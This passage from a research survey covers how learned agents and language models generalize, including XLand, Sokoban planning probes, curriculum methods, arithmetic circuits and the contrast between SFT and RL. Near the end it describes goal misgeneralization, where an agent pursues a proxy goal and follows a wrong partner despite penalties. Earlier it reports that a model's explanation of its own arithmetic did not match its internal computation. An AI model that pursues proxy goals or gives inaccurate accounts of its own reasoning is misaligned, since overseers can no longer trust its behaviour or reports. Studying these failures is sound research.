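Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, studied compositional generalization in an agent that follows written instructions in a simulated room. They trained it to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift the others, it did so almost perfectly. In a similar test, it placed objects on a bed or a tray with more than 90% accuracy, although it had only practiced lifting them.

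Negation was harder. In a room with a box and one other object, for example, the agent might be told to find something that is not a box. After training on negated instructions for six objects, it was right only 40% of the time when the instructions named other objects, so it usually went to the object it should have avoided. Accuracy rose to 60% with 40 training objects and 78% with 100.

The agent's point of view also mattered. Hill and colleagues compared the placing task in the 3D room with a version on a flat grid, which the agent saw from above. Both versions used only ten objects, and the agent practiced placing three of them. With the other seven, it succeeded 40% of the time on the grid and 63% in the room. When the grid view showed only a 5 × 5 area centered on the agent, success rose to 60%. Restricting the view without centering it did not help as much. Centering probably helps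 because an object one step to the agent's left then appears at the same place in its view wherever the agent is. One rule can cover many positions, whereas the Othello network needed separate rules for the same pattern in different rows.

Hill and colleagues also compared a classifier that saw one still image with an agent that could move. Both had to pick out an object by its color and shape. On new combinations of color and shape, the classifier was 80% accurate and the agent 100%. The agent saw each object from many angles, which works like extra training data. But it could also move closer to the objects, and it learned from rewards instead of labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of acting.

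### XLand and AdA

DeepMind's XLand is a simulated 3D world with a vast number of tasks. Each task combines a landscape, a set of other players and a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on 700,000 different games in this world. The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve, including Capture the Flag, which it had never played in training.

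Earning some reward is a low bar, and the agent often relied on trial and error. In one test, it had to reach an upper floor that had no ramp, which could not happen in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place and climbed it. Stooke and colleagues say that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may have learned to disturb its surroundings when it had no solution. In another test, it rearranged three cubes for almost a minute until they happened to satisfy the goal. These methods work in many tasks and don't require the agent to predict the result of each move.

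In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team tested a later agent, AdA, in a version of XLand with added rules, under which certain objects disappear when they meet and others appear in their place. The team could hide these rules, so that AdA had to discover them by experimenting. AdA had several attempts at each task and remembered the earlier ones, but its parameters did not change between attempts. On more than 80% of new tasks, its score improved with further attempts. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

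The new version of XLand allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger network. The team takes this as a sign that larger networks are more prone to overfit a small pool, which agrees with the regression experiments. A standard recurrent network could not adapt in these tasks, while networks with access to stored past activity adapted, and they improved as the memory got longer.

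### Recognizing an environment and learning a new one

*Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a predictive model can adapt to its surroundings without changing its parameters. In environment recognition, the model has stored the dynamics of each training environment and uses recent observations to identify the current one. In environment learning, the model works out the dynamics from the observations. The stored-task predictor corresponds to environment recognition, and ridge regression to environment learning.

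Let T be the number of steps the model has observed and N the number of training environments. Wang and colleagues derive these upper bounds on the prediction error in a new environment:

recognition error ≤ min[ (α/3)(N − 1)/√T, D ] + B

learning error ≤ √( 2|O||S||A| log(4|O|/ε) / T )

Here α is a constant, D is the largest difference between any two training environments, and B is the mismatch between the new environment and the closest stored one. |O|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions. The bound for learning holds with probability 1 − ε once T is large enough. With more observations, the bound for learning falls toward zero, but B does not shrink, so a model that relies on recognition keeps making errors in an unfamiliar environment.

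Adding training environments raises only the recognition bound, and making them more complex raises only the learning bound. Wang and colleagues infer that training on many simple environments favors learning. This is plausible but not proven, because a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. The learning bound is also very loose. For a fully visible environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and ε = 0.05, it applies only after about 360,000 steps, when it allows an error of 0.29. The bound takes almost 3 million steps to fall to 0.1.

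Wang and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of a pole balanced on a cart, varying gravity, the two masses and the pole's length. A network trained on four settings predicted the motion well in those settings but poorly in new ones. Training on 16 settings spread over a wide range worked about as well as training on 8,000 from a narrow range, and training on 8,000 from the wide range worked much better than either. Early in training, the four-setting network did better on new settings than it did once fully trained, which resembles the transient generalization in small networks.

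They also trained networks to predict the next image in a maze. All four training sets had 320 million images but differed in the number of mazes and the length of each recording. The table shows image quality in decibels (higher is better) after the network has observed 10,000 steps.

| Training mazes | Images per recording | Familiar mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 10,000 | 25.05 | 24.65 |
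| 128 | 10,000 | 26.00 | 21.52 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 20.48 | 20.31 |
| 128 | 100 | 21.77 | 19.63 |

With long recordings, training on more mazes improved predictions in new mazes by 3.1 decibels, roughly halving the squared error. With short recordings, the gain was only 0.7 decibels. Variety therefore helped much more when the network could observe each maze for long enough to learn its layout. Shuffling some of the earlier images also worsened predictions more for the network trained on 32,000 mazes than for the one trained on 128, as one would expect if the network trained on more mazes relied more on what it had just seen.

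Environment learning may not involve building a map. Wang and colleagues note that at a minimum it amounts to memorizing the current context. A network could store its view of a corridor and reproduce it later, as a lookup table would. Correctly predicting what lies at the end of an untried shortcut would be better evidence of a map.

### Adding predictions to the reward

Rewards can be rare, and an agent that gets none for a thousand steps has little to learn from. An auxiliary loss gives it something to predict at every step. AdA, for example, learns to predict its rewards for the current step and the next four by minimizing

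Σᵢ (r̂ᵢ − rₜ₊ᵢ)², for i = 0 to 4,

where r̂ᵢ is the predicted reward and rₜ₊ᵢ the actual one. Similar losses train it to predict the total reward still to come and its own improved choice of actions.

The prediction target determines what an agent has to represent. An agent that predicts rewards can ignore a picture on the wall that never affects them, but it has to represent the picture if it also predicts future images. If it instead predicts its own internal representations, as JEPAs do, it can leave out such detail.

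In the best-known early test, from 2016, Max Jaderberg and co-workers trained an agent in 3D mazes to also predict upcoming rewards and learn to change parts of its view. On average, it learned about ten times faster than a standard agent without these extra tasks. In 2022, Ankesh Anand and co-workers found that losses for predicting representations or images, combined with planning and more varied levels, improved generalization in Procgen. The same combination did not reliably help on new robot-arm tasks, so better predictions within one family of levels may not carry over to different tasks.

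XLand provides a less clear-cut ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to measure its effect. The agents had a module that predicted whether each part of the goal was true and estimated the value of each way to achieve the goal. Replacing it with a simpler design lowered the agents' score on their weaker tasks by about 30%. But the module also used the goal to direct the agents' attention, so the added predictions may account for only part of the drop.

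### Planning without a built-in model

The taxi experiments did not settle whether a network can search its map for a route. The clearest evidence that networks can learn to search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game from rewards alone. The agent is called model-free because its designers gave it no separate model of the environment and no planning procedure.

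Linear probes could predict from the agent's activity whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Together these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predicted routes became more accurate during the wait. The agent also made plans in puzzles with extra boxes and in puzzles where walls appeared or disappeared. This is close to the test of closing a street, but the evidence consists of individual examples rather than measured success rates.

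To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited its activity to remove a short route and suggest the start of a longer one. Edits to the final layer made the agent walk the longer route in 98.8% of cases and push a box along the longer route in 80.6%. Edits of the same size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network with the same design. Its memory contains grids of numbers that match the board, and each of these grids stands for a direction of movement. A high number in a "right" grid means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a plan in four steps:

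1. It marks squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Its connections extend these marks square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Where a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, so that another path can grow.
4. If two paths conflict, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other.

The connections used in the second step encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a learned world model. When Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly cleared the stored values in the 59 grids that represent paths, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 grids reduced it by 10.5%. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 puzzle after the researchers strengthened the path-extending connections by 40%.

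This network's design makes planning easier to learn because its memory has the same layout as the board and it runs several rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Neither study varied the number of training puzzles, so they don't show how much variety the agent needed to learn to plan.

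### Prioritized level replay

Stooke and colleagues used a simple adaptive curriculum in XLand. It kept a task only if random actions scored poorly on it and the agent usually did better than random actions but rarely scored high. Removing this filter lowered the score on the agents' weaker tasks by about 65%, a much larger effect than replacing the goal module.

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, rank levels by how badly the agent predicts its own results. At each step, the agent estimates the total reward V still to come. The temporal-difference error,

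δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

measures how much better or worse the step turned out than expected. The score of a level is the average size of these errors over an episode of T steps, where each step also counts later errors with decreasing weight:

S = (1/T) Σₜ | Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ |,

with λ between 0 and 1. If the agent always solves a level, it expects the reward and the errors are small. If it never solves the level, it expects nothing and the errors are also small. A level that it solves about half the time gets a high score, because each result is far from the average it expects.

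Before each episode, the algorithm chooses at random between a new level and one it has used before. For a replay, the probability of level i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_score(i) + ρ · P_stale(i).

P_score is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the highest-scoring level has rank 1. P_stale is proportional to the number of episodes since the level was last played, which keeps scores from going out of date. In Procgen, Jiang and colleagues set both ρ and β to 0.1. The second-ranked level then has about a thousandth of the weight of the first, so about nine replays in ten use the top level. After the replay, that level gets a new score and may no longer rank first.

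With 200 training levels per game, this method raised the average score on new Procgen levels by 28% over uniform sampling, with significant gains in 10 of the 16 games. Combined with a method that alters the images, it raised the score by 76%. In one set of mazes, an agent with access to 6,000 levels did better on new levels than one that sampled uniformly from about 4 billion. This qualifies the results on the number of levels, since a small, well-chosen set can be more useful than a huge one.

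Jiang and colleagues found that scoring levels by single-step errors helped in some games and hurt in others, though *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) calls such a score simple and effective. Prioritized level replay is still widely used, according to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026). In the AdA experiments, an adapted version of it worked better than a task filter like XLand's, and both clearly beat uniform sampling.

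### ACCEL: editing difficult levels

Prioritized level replay can only select from levels that a generator happens to produce, and a random generator rarely produces a complex level of just the right difficulty. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, therefore developed ACCEL, which makes small changes to levels that have already proved useful. In their maze experiments it works as follows:

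1. Start with empty rooms, and keep those with high scores in a buffer.
2. Pick a level from the buffer and train the agent on it.
3. Edit the level by adding or removing a few walls or moving the goal.
4. Let the agent play the edited level without learning from it, and calculate its score.
5. Add the edited level to the buffer if its score is high enough, then repeat from step 2.

The score estimates regret, which ACCEL cannot measure directly because the best possible policy is unknown. It uses the same formula as before but counts only errors where the agent did better than expected. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.5 on a maze it solves half the time. Only a success counts, with an error of +0.5, because a failure gives −0.5. The success is evidence that the maze is solvable and that the agent could do better than its average. Regret-based curricula can also be used to counter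 proxy goals.

ACCEL assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only a little, so levels near a useful one are often useful too. The training mazes gradually gained more walls and longer solutions, although the score does not directly reward complexity. On human-designed mazes, ACCEL's typical success rate was close to 100%, compared with less than 80% for a version of prioritized level replay that also trains only on selected levels.

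*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) showed how to modify prioritized level replay so that, if the agent and the curriculum reach an equilibrium where neither can improve against the other, the agent's policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret over the available levels. The same guarantee applies to ACCEL. However, training isn't guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium, and the proof is for true regret, which the algorithms only estimate.

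### The limits of simulated worlds

The number of tasks in a simulator can overstate their variety. Objects in the original XLand had only three colors and four shapes, and the physics and controls never changed. Its enormous task count comes mainly from combining the same parts. AdA failed a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, though people could solve it. The team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

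Simulators also remove real-world difficulties. In Hill and colleagues' room, the way to lift an object barely depends on its shape, so extending "lift" to a new object is much easier than it would be for a robot hand. The simple and realistic surroundings they compared were both simulated, and the more realistic one was still far simpler than an ordinary room.

Adaptive curricula must be able to restart the same level whenever the algorithm selects it, which is often impossible in the real world. Jiang and colleagues add that some domains are too complex to simulate faithfully. For example, a fully realistic driving simulator would need simulated drivers who behave like real ones, and building them would require solving the driving problem first.

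## Large language models: pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Like the taxi and Othello networks, a large language model first learns to predict the next token, but its training text covers a vast number of subjects. After this pretraining, developers usually train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate given answers, and in reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and learns from their scores. Researchers can rarely repeat pretraining with one pressure changed, so most of the evidence comes from examining the internals of finished models or from giving copies of the same model different kinds of further training.

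### Arithmetic from narrow rules

Arithmetic is a good test because the general rule is simple and a complete table of answers would be large. About 500,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers have a sum of at most 1,000. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models, including an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, solve such problems. They found neither a memorized table nor a single general algorithm.

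Many neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes numbers in that range more likely. Another type responds when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, each of these neurons also supports wrong answers, but their small contributions add up to favor the correct one, 158. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for accurate answers, and 91% of them fit a pattern the researchers had defined.

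When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit its pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on other problems. They also examined training checkpoints of another model, Pythia. The heuristic neurons appeared gradually, and removing 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. They found no sign of the late switch to a different method seen in grokking, although their analysis began only when the model was already good at arithmetic.

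A lookup table can also be one part of a more general method. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their method, from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, replaces the model's neurons with features that more often stand for a single concept, then graphs how these features influence one another. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they checked their main conclusions by changing the features' activity in the original model.

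To add 36 and 59, the model estimates that the sum is near 92 and, in parallel, computes that it ends in 5. Together these give 95. The model finds the last digit using something like a memorized table of one-digit sums. Such a table needs only 100 entries, but it helps with all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

The model also uses this narrow table in contexts that don't look like arithmetic, such as predicting the year in a citation. The first volume of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1960, and volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the model predicted 1995 in a citation of volume 36, the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active. Replacing it with the feature for adding two 9s changed the predicted year to 1998.

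When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. The traced computation was different, so a model's own explanation is weak evidence of how it computed an answer.

### One mechanism for numbers, months and hours

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a more unified account. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalized helix, and suggested that the models add by manipulating this helix with a "Clock" algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as only part of a mechanism that includes many other cues.

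In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that the model uses to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The neurons form groups, and each group computes where the sum falls on a circle with a particular period. The group with a period of 10, for example, tracks the sum's last digit. To find the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

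To test this, they copied the relevant activity from the problem "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction made it output 14. The model is right on 82% of questions about months when the interval is at most a year. For many of the questions it gets wrong, the error comes after the addition. For example, the model fails to name the month twenty months after October, but its internal activity contains the correct sum, 30. Across such failures, copying the activity into an addition problem recovered the correct sum 63% of the time.

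The accounts are easier to reconcile than the terms "algorithm" and "bag of heuristics" suggest. A neuron that responds to sums with certain last digits follows a narrow rule, but a group of these neurons can support general addition. Similarly, the Othello network's local rules together produce a usable representation of the board. Reusing one mechanism for several subjects also saves capacity, but none of these studies varied the pretraining data to test whether the pressure to save capacity produced the shared mechanism.

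### Circles and maps

A language model may represent a structure without using it to compute. When Llama reads the name of a month, its activations place the months on a circle. But Feucht and colleagues found that Llama adds months with the periods it uses for ordinary numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, and not with a period of 12. At the position where the model produces its answer, the circle of months appears several layers after the addition. By contrast, small networks trained only on modular addition compute with circles that match their modulus.

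In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 2 models as they processed place names. In the largest model, the probes explained about 91% of the variance in latitude and longitude for places around the world, but only about 36% for places in New York City. The model had therefore learned at least a coarse map from text. However, coordinates do not include roads or borders, and the probes do not show whether the model uses the coordinates.

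### Two-step facts

There is causal evidence that a language model can combine two facts about places to reach an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues traced a path inside the model from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas, so the model combines two-step computation with a more direct association.

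These are selected examples. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of the mechanism. The examples show that two-step recall can occur inside a language model, but not how often it occurs or which training data produced it.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, studied what data a network needs to learn such steps. Suppose a model learns that Austin is the capital of both the state containing Dallas and the state containing Houston. The two cities are interchangeable in this context. If the model then learns who governs the state containing Dallas, it can substitute Houston for Dallas and answer the same question.

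Two parts of an input are functionally equivalent if they have produced the same output in at least k shared contexts and never produced different outputs. The coverage of a training set is the set of all inputs reachable from a training example by swapping equivalent parts. A learner that relies only on such swaps has no basis for predicting the outputs for inputs outside the coverage.

Their main task has the form

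t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃),

where each x is one of n tokens. The first function produces a hidden intermediate result, like the state in the Dallas example, and the second combines it with x₃. The researchers filled in both functions at random, which removed most other regularities that a network might exploit.

With 50 tokens, accuracy outside the coverage stayed at chance (1 in 50) however long training lasted. With 5,000 training examples, every new combination of familiar steps was covered at k = 1, where a single shared context is enough in theory. In practice, a standard network needed about 20,000 examples, roughly a third of the 61,000 possible combinations, to solve nearly all of them. Networks learned combinations with more shared contexts faster and formed more similar internal representations of inputs with the same intermediate result.

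Chang and colleagues proved that a learner that needs k shared contexts requires on the order of n^c training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of tokens and c = 2.5 − 0.5/k. If k is 2, c is 2.25. They also measured the exponent for several tasks, and the table shows how much more data each task needs when the number of tokens doubles.

| Task | Measured exponent | Data needed for twice as many tokens |
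|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 2.26 | 4.8 times |
| Two steps, parallel version | 2.43 | 5.4 times |
| Three steps | 2.58 | 6.0 times |
| Three steps, written out | 1.76 | 3.4 times |

Increasing the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters barely changed these exponents. Larger networks memorized more tasks in several of the regression experiments, but size made little difference here because the networks lacked evidence about which inputs were interchangeable. The last row shows the effect of chain-of-thought training, in which the network writes down each intermediate result, as in the parity experiments.

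Coverage also helps explain grokking in two-step recall. In 2024, Boshi Wang and co-workers found that transformers could learn to combine facts long after they had fit the training data. The networks still failed to combine facts that had appeared in training only individually. Such facts have no shared two-step contexts that could establish an equivalence. Rare facts in ordinary text may have a similar problem, even if the model can recall each one separately.

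Some tasks remain hard even when the training data covers most possible combinations. Suppose a person's tax bracket depends on income and marital status, and the tax owed depends on the bracket and again on income. Two people in the same bracket are interchangeable for calculating the tax only if they have the same income. On an artificial task with this structure, networks still failed on new combinations after ordinary training on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible ones. Much longer training raised accuracy to 96%, but the network represented the intermediate result separately in different contexts instead of forming a single representation of it. Writing out the steps helped but did not fully solve the problem.

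Because its functions are random, the study tests one learning mechanism and does not estimate what language models can do. In real text, the same relation can appear in either step, and many relations have general properties that a model can learn. A model may therefore generalize beyond its coverage in ways that substitution alone does not explain.

### A card game with changed rules

Further training can make a pretrained model better or worse at following new rules. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two main methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on a card game. The model receives four cards and must use each value once in a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the instructions state the new rule.

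For a hand with a king, a 10 and two 2s, the training rule counts the king as 10, so 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 = 24 is a solution. The test rule counts the king as 13, so the same formula gives 27, but 13 + 10 + 2 ÷ 2 = 24 works.

Chu and colleagues also trained models to navigate city streets using compass directions such as north, then tested them with relative directions such as left. All the runs started from an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that had already gone through some SFT, and the two methods received the same amount of computation. The figures for new direction words are for single steps.

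| Test condition | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text, new direction words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images, new direction words | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new suit color | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
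| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Reinforcement learning improved results in every test, and SFT made them worse. But reinforcement learning's gain on new card values was small, and the model still failed on most hands. Gains also depended on how many times a program checked the model's answer and let it revise using the feedback. In the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning improved performance on the new rule by 0.48 percentage points with one checking step and 5.99 points with ten.

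The success of reinforcement learning also depended on the starting model. Without initial SFT, every run on the card game failed because the model gave long, unstructured answers that the checking program could not score. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore performance on the new rule.

Both methods trained on a single rule, so the variety of rules can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that the starting model already followed the rule in its instructions to some extent. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model itself produces, so it can improve the calculation without disturbing this ability. SFT trains the model to reproduce supplied answers, and the model can match all of them by always treating a king as 10. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the resistance to memorization as implicit regularization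 that comes from training on the model's own outputs.

*MEM1* (2025) reports a similar contrast on tasks with several questions. Researchers trained one model by reinforcement learning on tasks with two questions and another by SFT on tasks with one to three. On tasks with six questions, the reinforcement learning model answered an average of 1.63 correctly and the SFT model 0.09.

### Varied instructions and worked reasoning

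Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that SFT failed because the instructions never changed during training. They trained two models on Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then asked them to use the numbers 1 to 4. Success fell to zero. When they kept the new instructions but scored the answers by the old commands, the models succeeded 93% and 90% of the time. The models could still solve the puzzles but ignored the new instructions. The same failure probably also explains the 1.3% navigation score, which is far below what guessing among the relative directions would give.

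When the training instructions assigned random words to the four moves, the models had to read each assignment. After they trained this way on answers alone, their success rates with the numbered commands rose to 89% and 91%. The card game results, shown in the table for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, are less simple.

| Training method | Training rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
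|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Training on varied rules helped greatly when the new card values were within the range seen in training. It barely helped on the original test, where face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, because the training examples never used values above 10. Training on worked reasoning raised success on that test to 86% even with a fixed rule, so Lin and colleagues are right that SFT can generalize.

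The experiment shows that imitation can pass on a general method if the examples reveal its steps. It does not show that SFT can do without reinforcement learning, because the worked reasoning came from another model that the researchers had first trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the stage of training with the best average score across most of the tests.

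### Coverage of solution methods

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether SFT generalizes poorly because it receives too little data. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve kinds of reasoning outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had generated eight answers per problem.

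They therefore matched the data more closely:

- With as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, SFT came close to its results outside mathematics.
- Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match the total number, brought SFT level with reinforcement learning. Incorrect answers may help because they often contain correct intermediate steps.
- With the same total, a mixture of 90% answers from the reinforcement-learned model and 10% from a larger model did better than reinforcement learning.

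Some of the earlier difference may come from answer format rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the starting model scored 9.2%. SFT on one answer per problem from the larger model lowered this to 1.1%, which is worse than random guessing. A model that simply didn't know the subject should do about as well as guessing.

To see what the extra answers contributed, Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods used in them. It identified 138, many of them rare. In larger datasets, more of the rare methods appeared often enough to count as covered, and models trained on those datasets used rare methods more often and more successfully on new kinds of problems. This fits the vision and taxi experiments, where variety also mattered, but Hou and colleagues did not test adding rare methods while holding the amount of data fixed.

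They also proved a related result for a simplified transformer. Each problem has K correct methods, and the test problems contain the cue for only one of them. SFT generalizes to methods that each make up at least 1/log K of its training answers, and at most log K methods can be that common. It succeeds at most half the time on methods that make up 1/K or less. Reinforcement learning handles all K methods because its reward treats every correct answer equally, while SFT copies the frequencies in its data. The theorem therefore supports the claim that SFT generalizes to well-covered methods, but it does not show that SFT can match reinforcement learning on every method.

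### Path planning

The dispute over SFT and reinforcement learning is partly about where the training data come from. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyzed this formally for pathfinding in a graph, where the network receives a start and a target and must write out a valid path. They assume that the network's choice of next node depends only on the target i and the current node j.

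Let N(i, j, k) be the number of times that node k comes next in the training paths. The best solution for SFT gives k the probability

P(k | i, j) = N(i, j, k) / Σₖ′ N(i, j, k′).

This is a lookup table like the taxi table of current positions and destinations, but it stores frequencies instead of single moves. If a pair of target and current node never appears in training, the formula does not constrain the network's answer. But the theorem allows any function of the two nodes, so it does not cover how a network might fill such gaps by sharing structure between pairs.

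In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a correct path gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect path gets 0. Wang and colleagues proved that, with this reward and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, each update has the same loss as SFT on the correct paths the network has just produced. The advantage of reinforcement learning comes from exploration, which lets the network find correct paths that were not in the original data. This helps explain why SFT did so well in the experiments by Lin and Hou and their colleagues, where the best training answers came mostly or entirely from models that had already explored through reinforcement learning.

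Exploration can also narrow over time. In experiments on a graph with 100 nodes, a model trained with this form of reinforcement learning reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but eventually produced only one path for each pair. As the paths became less varied, accuracy on new pairs began to fall. A penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved more variety but limited accuracy on the training pairs.

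Another method, Q-learning, trains the network to estimate the future reward of each possible move. If it received a reward only for complete valid paths, its estimates lost the structure of the graph and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. A different reward gave 1 for reaching the target and subtracted 1 for every move along a connection that does not exist. With this reward, the estimates approach

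A(j, k) + R(i, k) − 1

for every next node other than the target. Here A(j, k) is 1 if a connection leads from j to k, and R(i, k) is 1 if the target can be reached from k. Otherwise they are 0. A next node that satisfies both conditions gets the highest estimate, 1.

In a simplified transformer, the two parts occupy separate sets of parameters. For 100 nodes, they take about 20,000 numbers, compared with a million for a table of every combination of target, current node and next node. The result is close to a map, though it stores which nodes can be reached instead of searching for a route. The reward also supplies much of the map by marking each missing connection, and the proof requires training to keep trying every combination. Whether reinforcement learning favors a map therefore depends on what information the reward provides and what the network explores.

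### New games without instructions

The language models in these experiments are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Evidence about the best models comes largely from their behavior, and ARC-AGI-3 is one of the more relevant tests. It consists of interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people could solve all of the test's games when it was released, while frontier models scored under 1%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

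The November scores are strong evidence that a language model can work out unfamiliar rules during a game. If the game was new to the model, a stored list of moves would not be enough. The face-card test is much easier in this respect because its instructions state the changed rule.

The same model scored both 70.3% and 100%, so some of its failures on the standard setup probably came from how the test presents the games or lets the model work on them, rather than from rules it could not work out. Similarly, the taxi network had learned more than its poor routes suggested.

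Several mechanisms could explain the scores. The model might represent a game's state and rules in its internal activity, write them out as it reasons, or combine familiar game patterns with trial and error. It may also have been trained on similar games, so part of its success could come from recognizing a type of environment. Probes and causal interventions during play could help distinguish these possibilities, as they did for Sokoban.

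We also cannot tell from the rise in scores since March which training pressure was responsible, because the scores come from different models that may differ in size, data and reinforcement learning. A high score shows that a model can discover what a game rewards, but not which goal it would pursue when its training rewarded several goals equally.

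## Which goal a reinforcement learning agent learns when several fit its training

Reward depends on what an agent does, and agents with different goals can behave the same way throughout training. If a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a level, an agent whose goal is to reach the coin and an agent whose goal is to go right earn the same reward. Going right is then a proxy goal, one that earns nearly as much reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behavior in other settings. Testing on more levels with the coin at the right-hand end cannot show which goal the agent learned, because both goals lead to the same behavior until someone moves the coin.

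### Failures of skill and failures of goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in two ways. It had to visit colored spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world, and during training it could follow an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a failure of skill. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still moved competently around the obstacles, but it followed the partner and repeatedly incurred penalties.

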